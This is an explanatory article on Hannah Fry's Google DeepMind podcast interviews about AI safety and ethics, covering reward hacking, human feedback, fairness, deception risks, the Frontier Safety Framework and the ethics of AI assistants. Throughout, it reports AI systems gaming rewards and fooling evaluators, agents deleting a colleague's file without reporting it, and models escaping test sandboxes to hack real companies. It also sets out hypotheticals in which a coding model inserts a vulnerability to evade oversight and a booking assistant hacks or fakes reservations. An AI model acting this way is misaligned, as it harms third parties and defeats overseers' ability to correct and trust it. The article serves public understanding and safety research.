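# Hannah Fry's podcast interviews with DeepMind's safety and ethics researchers

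## The podcast and its first safety and ethics episodes, 2019 to 2022

*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* is a series about artificial intelligence (AI) that the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry has presented since August 2019. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, launched it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups to form Google DeepMind, and the podcast took the new name. Most of the guests work at the company. Fry has talked to them about games, protein folding and weather forecasts, and in a minority of episodes about how to make AI systems safe and who might be harmed by them. Those episodes show how a leading AI company has explained the dangers of its work to people with no technical background.

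The podcast was planned for that audience from the start. In *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, Fildes and Christie (2019) wrote that the company had spent 12 months choosing topics with Fry, and that other AI podcasts mostly served technical listeners. They had also noticed plenty of discussion about what AI might do to the world but little about how it is researched, so they began with what AI researchers "actually do all day". The first season had eight episodes. Fildes, Yousif and colleagues (2022) announced a second, with nine episodes and more than 30 interviews, and named "difficult ethical questions" as one of its themes. Since 2024 a typical episode has been one long conversation with one guest. The series is still running. Moon FM, a podcast directory, lists a 2026 episode with Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at the company.

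### Fry and the company that commissions her

Fry came to the subject from applied mathematics. Her doctoral thesis at University College London (UCL) dealt with the deformation of droplets, according to Wikipedia's *Hannah Fry*, and as a professor there she studied patterns in human behaviour. In January 2025 she moved to Cambridge as the university's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics, an appointment that Freiberger (2024), in *Hannah Fry will join us in Cambridge!*, reported. A 2026 speaker biography from the consultancy Gartner confirms the chair and adds that she is president of the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. (The programme's own site, Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, still has her at UCL.)

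Fry had written about AI before the podcast began, in her 2018 book *Hello World*, which is about the algorithms that already influence court rulings, medical diagnoses and policing. Penguin, its publisher, describes the book as examining whether algorithms improve on the humans they replace. Fry argues that neither algorithms nor humans deserve blind trust. She ends the book by asking readers to treat algorithms like any other source of power, questioning their decisions and finding out who benefits. She has kept this view since moving to Cambridge. The abstract of her talk for Gartner includes the sentence "humans are flawed, machines are flawed", and leaves open who should be the final arbiter.

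By December 2025 Fry was making a larger claim. At the end of an interview with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, she told listeners that "AGI is not a distant thought experiment anymore", according to the transcript of the Google DeepMind episode. Legg defines "minimal" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Fry added that we are standing on the bend of an exponential curve, although an exponential has no bend, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. Nothing in *Hello World* depended on AGI being close. The setting of her claim matters because she made it on the company's programme, straight after talking to one of the people trying to build AGI.

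Google DeepMind advertises the series with the words "No hype. No spin", a hard promise for a company to keep about itself. It commissions the programme, and the current credits list Emma Yousif, who co-wrote the 2022 announcement on the company's blog, as commissioner and producer. Fildes and Christie were open about featuring mostly their own staff, calling it "a practical decision" because it made recording easier and let them test ideas.

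DeepMind's podcast is open to the usual objection that a company hiring an outside presenter borrows that person's independence, but its weak point is probably the guest list, more than anything Fry does in the studio. Every guest named in the table below worked for the company at the time, and while listeners can notice a guest dodging a question, they cannot hear from critics who were never invited. However, DeepMind's reading lists do send listeners to outside investigations, including some that are unflattering to the AI industry, and Fry had published her scepticism about algorithms a year before the first episode. Early reviewers do not seem to have objected to the arrangement. In *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), on the American Mathematical Society's blog, the mathematician Vanessa Rivera-Quinones praised the analogies and the access to researchers, and did not discuss who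 paid for the podcast.

| Date | Episode or topic | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2019 | "AI, Robot" | Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike, Raia Hadsell, Jackie Kay, Murray Shanahan | Robotics and AI safety |
| 3 September 2019 | "AI for everyone" | Verity Harding, Lila Ibrahim, William Isaac, Silvia Chiappa | Misuse, bias and fairness |
| 25 January 2022 | "Speaking of intelligence" | Geoffrey Irving, Laura Weidinger, Chris Dyer, Angeliki Lazaridou, Lisa Anne Hendricks | Language models and their harms |
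| 2022 | "Fair for all" | DeepMind researchers | Diversity and representation |
| August 2024 | Building safe AI | Anca Dragan | Safety and alignment |
| 2024 | Regulation | Nicklas Lundblad | How governments should regulate AI |
| November 2024 | AI assistants | Iason Gabriel | Ethics of assistants that act for a user |
| April 2025 | Consciousness | Murray Shanahan | Philosophy of AI |
| 9 and 16 October 2025 | Cybersecurity (two parts) | Four Flynn | AI in attack and defence |
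| December 2025 | AGI | Shane Legg | Arrival of AGI and ethical reasoning in machines |

### "AI, Robot" and the brick that scored without being stacked

The series first took up safety in its fourth episode, which also covered the robotics laboratory. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) lists the episode's topics as robot arms learning to pick up plastic bricks, followed by "key questions about using AI safely in the real world". Two of the five guests, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, worked on safety. DeepMind promoted the episode on YouTube with a line from Leike, who has since led alignment research at OpenAI and at Anthropic. DeepMind's *AI, Robot* quotes him as wanting systems to do "something we actually wanted, not just what we said we wanted".

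Closing the gap between those two things is the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. In 2019 this was mostly a mathematical problem of how to score the system's behavior. Much of DeepMind's best-known work used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The rule that computes the score is the reward function. What the designers want affects the program only to the extent that they write it into that rule.

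In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues, including Leike and Legg, described a good example in a DeepMind article called *Specification gaming*. It came from earlier DeepMind work in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red brick on top of a blue one. They needed a number that would go up when this happened, and chose the height of the red brick's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the brick.

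The arm flipped the red brick upside down on the table instead of stacking it on the blue one. The program was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and both moves raise that face by one brick's height. They score about the same, but flipping a brick is far easier than gripping it, lifting it, lining it up and letting go.

Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as literally stated without achieving its purpose. The learning method had worked correctly by finding behaviour that scored well. The article's subtitle calls specification gaming "the flip side of AI ingenuity", because the same kind of search also produces solutions people admire, such as the surprising moves of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo.

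Designers could repair the brick reward, for instance by adding points only when the red brick rests on the blue one, but somebody has to notice the loophole first. 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview with a writer on AI, describes an old example. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination scored more points by going round in circles. Its designers had rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it, so every lap earned points. Subtracting points for moving away closes that loophole, and the fix is obvious to anyone who has watched the bicycle. For tasks like "tidy the kitchen" or "write a fair summary", nobody can list the loopholes in advance, and it is not even clear what to measure.

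### Learning from human feedback

If people cannot write down the score, a program can perhaps learn it from their judgements of its behaviour. This approach is called learning from human feedback. DeepMind's reading list for "AI, Robot" includes two accounts of it, one from DeepMind's own blog and one from OpenAI's, and both describe the same joint experiment of 2017. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was the first author of the paper on the experiment, and Leike and Legg were co-authors.

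Their most famous demonstration taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A backflip is a good test because people recognise one at once and find it very awkward to define in terms of joint angles and speeds. The procedure ran as a loop:

1. The robot moved about, at first at random.
2. A person watched two short video clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip.
3. A second program, the reward model, adjusted itself to predict such choices.
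4. The robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the score, and produced new clips for the person to compare.

The third step needs a way to turn "this one is better" into numbers. Suppose that the reward model gives the first clip a total score of $R_1$ and the second a total of $R_2$. The researchers took the probability that a person would prefer the first clip to be

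$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time. If the first clip scores two points more, the formula predicts that people will choose it about 88% of the time. When a person's choice differs from the prediction, training shifts the scores towards that choice. The method is practical because, after enough comparisons, the model can score clips that nobody has looked at.

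The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot practiced for around 70 hours in simulation, nearly all of it unwatched. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

This approach removes one cause of the brick problem, since nobody has to guess which measurement stands for "stacked". Another cause remains, because the program now trains to satisfy a model of what a person approves of, and people base their approval on what they can see. The same team discovered this when training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluators as if it was holding it. The evaluators' judgments were wrong as well as the formula. The team added visual cues to help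 the evaluators judge depth, but this fix also depends on somebody noticing the problem.

### Google's models on a 2026 test

Specification gaming, which researchers now more often call reward hacking, still occurs in AI systems newer than the robot arm. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public set of safety tests, one of which measures it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents "cheat to complete ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released two weeks earlier, cheated in 8.0% of runs. The highest rate that Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model, and the lowest was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

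In one case Faisal describes, an agent had the job of freeing space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Like the agent that upturned the brick, it met its stated goal, but this time somebody else lost their work.

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, so they presumably contain more tempting shortcuts than a normal day's work, and 62.8% is not an estimate of how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats its users. Gray Swan's definition is also broader than the one in the DeepMind article, since it covers crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. The figures are still useful for comparing models. Two models from one company differ by a factor of nearly eight on the same test, so something developers do affects how often models cheat. No company has reduced the rate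 to zero, seven years after Krakovna and Leike appeared on the podcast.

Small cheats may matter beyond the tasks in which they occur. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same tests, cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also reports that in July, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

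### Bias, fairness and language models

Two weeks after "AI, Robot", the podcast released "AI for everyone", about people whom AI was already affecting. The episode had different guests and, going by Rivera-Quinones's summary, different worries. Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics group, worried that people would use AI in ways its makers had not intended. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, spoke about the responsibility that comes with building technology for so many people. The episode's main example was criminal justice, where an algorithm might make rulings more consistent but might also repeat the racial prejudice in its data. William Isaac argued that algorithms are not necessarily more objective than humans. He and Silvia Chiappa, both research scientists, stressed how hard it is to define and measure fairness.

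The second difficulty is a mathematical result. Its best-known illustration, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, is on the reading list for DeepMind's episode *AI for everyone*. ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Among people in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against about 23% of white defendants. The program's maker replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, in that a high score meant much the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

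Both sides could be right, as a made-up example shows. Take two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. A program flags 50 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In each group a flag is right 80% of the time, and in each the program catches 80% of those who reoffend. Now look at the people who would never have reoffended. In group A the program wrongly flags 10 out of 50, or 20%. In group B it wrongly flags 4 out of 80, or 5%. An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be on the list. As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all of these measures at once, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness counts. (The recorded rates may themselves reflect biased policing, which makes matters worse.)

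The second-season episode "Speaking of intelligence", released on 25 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, was about large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing on the internet. In the episode notes, DeepMind called the results "very convincing" and warned of "significant ethical challenges". The guests included Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and Laura Weidinger, who studied AI's social effects. A few weeks earlier, Weidinger had been the lead author of a long DeepMind report on the risks of language models, with Irving, Isaac and Gabriel among the co-authors. It listed 21 risks, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use and users trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human.

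That episode's reading list links to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), which deserved more attention. Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tried to stop a model from producing abusive text, using an automatic toxicity score as their guide. The score improved a great deal, but the model got worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in the dialects some of them use, apparently because the scorer tended to treat such text as toxic. Human readers also often disagreed with the scorer about the passages it still marked as toxic. As in the brick experiment, the researchers pushed hard on a measurable stand-in for what they wanted and got something else, but here the result was also socially harmful.

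The podcast mostly kept alignment and ethics apart. In 2019 it covered alignment in the episode on robots, and DeepMind's reading list for that episode included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an article on AI's "existential threat". Bias and fairness came two weeks later, with sentencing software and a game about automated hiring. The 2022 season repeated the division, with "Fair for all" covering why diversity and representation are "vital for AI". The separation is understandable in a series for beginners, and researchers in the two fields often worked apart as well, but a listener could easily conclude that alignment concerns future robots while ethics concerns present-day data. "Speaking of intelligence", which featured both Irving and Weidinger, came closest to joining the two subjects.

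Alignment also received less attention in the second season than in the first. None of DeepMind's one-line summaries of the nine 2022 episodes mentions alignment or safety, even though one episode was about the path to AGI. The podcast first devoted an episode to the subject in August 2024, when Fry interviewed Anca Dragan.

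## Anca Dragan on building safe AI, August 2024

Google DeepMind released Fry's 38-minute interview with Anca Dragan, *AI Safety...Ok Doomer*, on 28 August 2024. The title plays on "OK boomer", a phrase young people use to dismiss their elders' opinions. "Doomer" is a usually unkind word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, so the joke is on those who worry most about AI safety. The questions in the show notes are serious, though, and include "How do we prevent existential threats?" and "Why is alignment so important?"

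Dragan leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She trained as a roboticist, runs a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked one day a week for six years at the self-driving car company Waymo. Her job covers the safety of the current Gemini models and their successors. She had also co-written a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, so she was unlikely to dismiss warnings of an AI catastrophe.

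*Lessons from Anca Dragan*, a web page that paraphrases her interviews and papers, includes a comparison with bridges from her conversation with Fry. Engineers design a bridge to be safe from the start rather than adding safety afterwards, and Dragan wants AI developers to work the same way. The comparison is good on timing but makes the field seem more advanced than it is, because AI developers have no equivalent of the load that a bridge engineer can specify. Dragan would probably agree, since in the abstract of a July 2025 lecture, *What to optimize for*, she called what to optimise "the deeper and harder question than how to optimize".

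She also told Fry that she rejects the division between AI ethics and work on catastrophic risk, and her team does both. The podcast's first two seasons had mostly kept the two separate.

Dragan's main technical subject was scalable oversight, methods that let people judge AI work too hard or too long to check unaided. For example, a person who cannot follow a long program might have a second model point out suspicious lines. She added that oversight is not enough because a system cannot ask about everything, so it also has to predict what a person would say in situations nobody has asked about.

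### How a system learns the wrong goal

Dragan explained the reasoning behind these concerns in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, an October 2024 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. She recalled worrying in 2015 about how a robot told to clean up a room would know to leave alone a beautiful house of cards it found there. She said researchers had been pretending that a perfect reward function "falls from the sky". She thinks that learning from human feedback was a step forward but did not solve the problem.

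Learning from people's choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption, which the formula in the backflip experiment is also based on, is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they tend to pick what is better for them and their mistakes are random. *Lessons from Anca Dragan* paraphrases an earlier talk in which she called this model useful but wrong and warned that a small error in the wrong place can ruin the learned reward.

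Suppose that people cannot check the facts, and choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time. Under the backflip formula, the reward model would score the wrong answer one point higher. Ten thousand more comparisons would only make that estimate more precise, because more data averages out random mistakes but not mistakes that consistently favor confident answers.

In Dragan's own example, a user asks an AI model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, but would probably have rated an honest "sorry, it's full" lower. Better oversight could help, since a user who saw the hack would have objected, but Dragan doubted that scalable oversight would ever be perfect.

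Faulty feedback is one of three ways she said a system can end up with the wrong goal. Another is that training may never include something bad. She and her colleagues at Berkeley used to illustrate this with a robot that has never encountered lava, has no basis for treating it as good or bad, and then finds some on the shortest path to its destination.

Her remaining route involves things that are good in small amounts and bad in large ones, such as persuasion. Suppose $x$ units of persuasion have a true value of $4x - x^2$, and training only covers amounts between 0 and 1. Over that range the value rises from 0 to 3, so a program that fits a straight line learns roughly $3x$. At $x = 10$ it predicts a value of 30, but the true value is −60.

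Dragan's partial remedy for the last two problems is to keep the system uncertain. A program that has seen only a little persuasion should not conclude anything about a lot of it. But she conceded that uncertainty does not correct consistently biased feedback. She also cited an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere, who trained models on human feedback for tasks where they already knew the correct reward. The evaluators' ratings went up while the models' actual performance went down.

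### From a wrong goal to deception

Dragan said the models of 2024 already had imperfect goals, but a wrong goal need not do much harm by itself. The result might be a chatbot that puts emojis in everything. She feared an agent that could pursue a wrong goal coherently in situations unlike its training. She calls this "optimized misalignment" and treats it as a separate danger from misuse, accidents and systemic risks.

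Dragan borrowed an example from a colleague. A model writes code for Google and gets good feedback whenever engineers deploy one of its changes. Some changes have subtle faults that reviewers miss, so the reward model learns to score deployment highly, when people wanted working code. Later the company trusts the model enough to let it run experiments with fewer checks. The model can then score highest by inserting a vulnerability that lets it deploy code with no oversight.

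People often ask Dragan how a model could be clever enough to do that but too stupid to see that nobody wants it. She answers that it would not be too stupid. By 2024, Gemini could tell her that the owner probably cared about the house of cards. But developers cannot reliably turn such knowledge into the goal they train the model to pursue.

Dragan thinks asking the model what people want is promising, but she found its answers unstable. She described asking whether it would be acceptable to make people merely think they were happy if making them truly well off were too costly. The model answered no when it was told to give a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when it was told to give only a yes or no.

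An agent has a reason to deceive people when it can predict that they would reject its goal, because it does better by hiding what it is doing. An agent with the same wrong goal that doesn't know people would object has no reason to hide, so people get plenty of chances to correct it. Dragan assumes here that developers have also taught the agent to ask for oversight of consequential decisions. Giving a model a better understanding of people could therefore make this kind of failure harder to detect, even though it sounds like progress on alignment.

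The argument also depends on the model planning well in unfamiliar situations, which was its least certain step. Dragan suggested that a network might learn to plan because planning helps it predict what people will do next, and that later training could then direct this ability toward a new goal. She also thought developers might deliberately train a network to pursue many different goals until it could plan for a new one without an explicit search. She presented these as possibilities that would be hard to rule out, with only early evidence of anything like this happening. She said she did not know whether optimized misalignment was the most important threat.

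Dragan's position had changed. In an undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's page *Anca Dragan*, which lists her only as a Berkeley professor, she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI "anytime soon", but she expected that "capable yet narrow" tools could have side effects catastrophic for society. In both the statement and her 2024 talk, she attributes the danger to the AI's objective. The earlier danger required only a capable tool and a carelessly specified objective, while the 2024 scenario requires something closer to the general ability she had doubted. The earlier concern still deserves attention, partly because it does not depend on any forecast about AGI.

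### Hassabis on testing for deception first

Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder and chief executive, had discussed the same subject with Fry two weeks earlier. In Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), he said deception was the first dangerous ability he would test for, because nobody can trust a deceptive model's results on the other tests. He would also test for agency and self-replication.

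His reasoning applies to any test of behaviour. If a model does badly on a test of whether it can help make a weapon, examiners would normally conclude that it lacks the ability. But a dangerous model would also do badly if it could recognise the test and hide what it can do.

The show notes for Dragan's episode recommend *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), in which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind piloted tests of this kind on the Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning. In one persuasion test, participants thought they were learning about a topic with a helpful assistant, but the model had secret instructions to get them to do something risky, such as clicking a suspicious link. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities in any of the four areas, but they flagged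 early warning signs.

Those findings are out of date, since Gemini 1.0 is several generations old. The researchers gave the model its hidden aim, so they measured how well it could deceive when told to. Dragan fears a model that deceives because its training rewarded deception, and repeating the same test on a newer model would not check for that.

At least one safety-minded listener was somewhat disappointed that Hassabis said little about risks and safety plans in his interview. The complaint seems fair. Hassabis admitted that nobody knows how to contain an AGI smarter than people, and thought that sandboxing (running a system in a sealed-off environment) would be good enough only for intermediate systems. For more advanced systems, he was relying on better ideas being available by the time they were needed, perhaps with AI tools helping to monitor the next AI. Dragan was more specific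 about methods, and her episode pointed listeners to a company policy. Whether that policy amounts to a safety plan depends on what it commits the company to do.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The policy is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Dragan, King and Dafoe announced in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. At the time, the company described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

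Under the framework, researchers trace the ways a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then identify the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. DeepMind called this minimum a critical capability level in the launch text, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. One such level, for autonomy, was a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.

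DeepMind said it would run "early warning evaluations" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of the first version, says the tests were planned for every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning. The warning has to come early enough that a model cannot pass the critical level between tests.

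The response combines security measures, meant to stop anyone stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), with deployment measures, which limit what users can get the model to do. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff respond to an alarm by assessing how close the model is to the critical level and drawing up a response plan. If the model has reached that level, the company also needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model. But if staff judge that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alarm. That is sensible when the alarm was too sensitive, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of a company that wants to release its product.

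The first version had seven critical levels, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It had none for deception or manipulation, though it was DeepMind's main safety policy when Hassabis told Fry in August 2024 that deception came first.

Version 2.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, added levels for instrumental reasoning. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, summarises the framework's measures for detecting and monitoring "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, later described the new levels as warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively".

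That article introduced version 3.0 in September 2025. The new version extended the policy to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, and added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level when someone could use it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. A company representative told Axios that new evaluations for this involved human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The company classes manipulation as misuse, so the level covers people exploiting a persuasive model rather than cases like Dragan's booking assistant, which in another version of her story talks the user into wanting a different restaurant.

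Version 3.1 introduced a lower kind of threshold in April 2026, the "tracked capability level", which now covers deception by the model itself. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when it can learn enough about its own circumstances, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then assesses the risk periodically and adds extra safeguards on internal use if it finds the risk unacceptable.

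*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the earlier warnings but called this definition "notably vague". The reviewer could not tell which tests would determine whether a model had reached the threshold, and thought this threshold was arguably the most important one to get right. The new governance section also does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

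Dragan's episode addresses only part of the complaint about Hassabis. A listener who followed up its reading list in August 2024 would have found a testing procedure and some early results, more than Hassabis had offered. DeepMind wrote most of its policy on deception after the interview, and the part that Hassabis wanted to test first is still the weakest.

### Gemini's test on real companies

The framework relies on tests, and one went wrong in May 2026, when Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation by the security firm Irregular. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributed the accident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. *The Wall Street Journal* first made the incident public in September, and TechSpot wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security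 tests* (2026) that Google "kept it quiet for months". Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, saw wider risks in how testers contain AI agents and handle login credentials.

In Dragan's terms, the incident as described in these accounts looks more like an accident than optimized misalignment. Nothing in them suggests that Gemini had a hidden goal or tried to deceive its testers. But the incident counts against Hassabis's confidence that ordinary sandboxing would be enough for intermediate systems. The sandbox failed because somebody misconfigured it, which can happen long before a model is smarter than the people containing it.

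The framework was also poorly suited to this kind of failure. Under version 3.1, published a month before the test, the company must have deployment safeguards against misuse, including hacking, before it releases a sufficiently capable model to outsiders. These safeguards are not required for internal use or further development, and a contractor's evaluation is not clearly either internal use or a release to outsiders. Under the same version, the company aims to share information with governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That aim would not cover a break-in by a model below that level, even if the victims were real.

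## Iason Gabriel on the ethics of AI assistants, November 2024

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher on Google DeepMind's ethics team, studies what an AI system acting for one person owes to everyone else, such as the person who lost a restaurant table to the user in Dragan's story of the booking assistant. He taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked at the United Nations before joining Google. Fry interviewed him for 44 minutes in Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of AI Assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2024), released on 11 November.

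The episode draws on *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a paper of more than 200 pages with 57 authors, most of them at Google. It examines what would follow if AI agents became common. Gabriel told Fry that the lead authors asked specialists in privacy, safety, economics and other fields what their subject would look like in a world with a million or a billion agents.

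Four months later Google Workspace, the company's office-software team, published a shortened transcript, *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025). It leaves out the segments on value alignment, deception, unequal access to agents and Gabriel's own theory of alignment, which together take up about 12 of the 44 minutes. Any shortened version has to omit something, but Gabriel's theory counts the developer as a party whose interests can conflict with the user's, and this version opens by mentioning Google's own new assistant products.

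### Assistants, coaches and companions

Gabriel described an assistant to Fry as a kind of agent that has "a special relationship with the user" and does what the user tells it to "within reason". An assistant could draft a letter to a landlord, as a chatbot can, and then send it, read the reply and book the plumber, planning the steps itself.

Gabriel's hopeful picture began with assistants that nearly existed in 2024, such as calendar managers and tutors. He then imagined a research helper that had read every scientific paper, and a coach that kept people to their goals and protected them from distractions. The coach is the difficult case, because a good coach sometimes has to refuse what its user wants at that moment. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that what people click on is a poor guide to what is good for them, and that a person's wishes can conflict with their long-term health.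 They expect guidance to come partly from users and partly from principles that society chooses, which gives developers building a coach today little practical help.

Fry asked whether we want to think of AI as human. Gabriel thought some human likeness was useful, since most people would rather talk to an assistant than type, but he worried about people forgetting that they were talking to an AI. He also said there was "a lot of evidence" that AI companions can be very beneficial. He said that users report better mental health and that some get on better with other people after rehearsing conversations with a companion.

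Gabriel had been more guarded that summer. In *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed him and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who co-wrote the paper and does not work for Google. Gabriel said only that close bonds with the companion app Replika were not necessarily harmful, based on preliminary evidence.

Later studies support something between the two statements. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and continued to do so over a week. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 participants, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported in 2025, those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy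 use, and ChatGPT is not primarily a companion. But relief that lasts a week is weak evidence about a relationship that may last years, and Gabriel told Fry that these relationships should be good for people's long-term health.

Gabriel also wanted companions to preserve the user's autonomy, and suggested that they should check in with users and push back on certain things. He was firmest that AI should not pretend to be human. That rule is probably the easiest to enforce, but it does little about attachment. He told Hendrix of a study in which 90% of Replika users considered their companions essentially human-like, though they presumably knew they were using an app. He also worried that people who confide in a companion are trusting the company behind it, and may find it hard to leave.

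Vallor explained how an AI companion could help someone and still be bad for them. She and Gabriel judge a relationship by four values: benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care. A companion might relieve loneliness, which is a benefit, while its user gradually loses the ability to make friends, which damages flourishing. If the company then switched it off, the user would be worse off than before. Hendrix brought up a Replika user who liked having no friction with a robot. Vallor doubted that a setting for more friction would help, since people would choose the kind that adds excitement and avoid the painful kind they learn from.

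### Value alignment with four parties

Researchers have usually discussed alignment as a problem between an AI system and one person, or one group of people. Gabriel's alternative is tetradic value alignment, which has four parties:

- The assistant has goals from its design and training, and may have an incentive to change what the user wants into something easier to deliver.
- The user has preferences, interests and values, which may conflict with one another.
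- The developer usually wants satisfied users, but also has commercial, national or ideological aims.
- Society includes the other users and everybody who does not use the assistant.

Gabriel and colleagues call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense in any of six ways. They add two cases in which it harms the user or society and nobody gains. All eight failures could happen when, for example, a user named Maya asks her assistant to book a hospital's last early appointment with a skin specialist.

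| Who gains | Who loses | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It scores points for completed bookings, so it talks Maya into seeing the wrong specialist |
| Assistant | Society | It gets its booking by convincing Maya that a harmless rash is an emergency, and a sicker patient waits |
| User | Society | It reserves ten appointments under false names so that Maya can choose |
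| Developer | User | It steers Maya to a private clinic that pays the developer a fee |
| Developer | Society | It checks the hospital's website every second to make the product look fast, and the site slows down for everyone |
| Society | User | It hides the appointment from Maya because the health service wants fewer visits |
| Nobody | User | It books the wrong day |
| Nobody | Society | It reserves the appointment and then crashes, so no patient gets it |

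The false names come from an example that Vallor gave Hendrix. A user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner, and the assistant books a table, then fills the rest of the room with 50 fake reservations. The request is innocent, and the user might never find out how the assistant kept the restaurant quiet.

The list leaves out an assistant that favours the user at the developer's expense. Strong privacy protection, for example, might keep valuable data from the company. According to the paper, such an assistant could be aligned with people's values and still fail as a business.

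Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "disproportionately", because an assistant is supposed to take its user's side to some extent. It seems fair for an assistant to check for cancellations at three in the morning, but not to invent symptoms. Gabriel and colleagues want to draw the line using principles that come from a fair process of public deliberation. They also think people have rights that limit this kind of weighing. Maya's assistant should not read other patients' records to find someone who might give up a slot, even if the swap would do more good than harm.

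Hospitals already treat the most urgent cases first, and most people accept that rule, so the theory gives a usable answer there. There is much less agreement about how to allocate flats, jobs and concert tickets. The paper acknowledges that developers often settle the principles in private, and predicts that people will keep asking them, "Who gave you the right to decide?" It cites projects in which representative samples of the public help write the rules, but in 2024 these were still experiments. The theory works well as a checklist of who might be wronged, but it is much less help in judging how much favouritism is too much, which developers will have to do every day.

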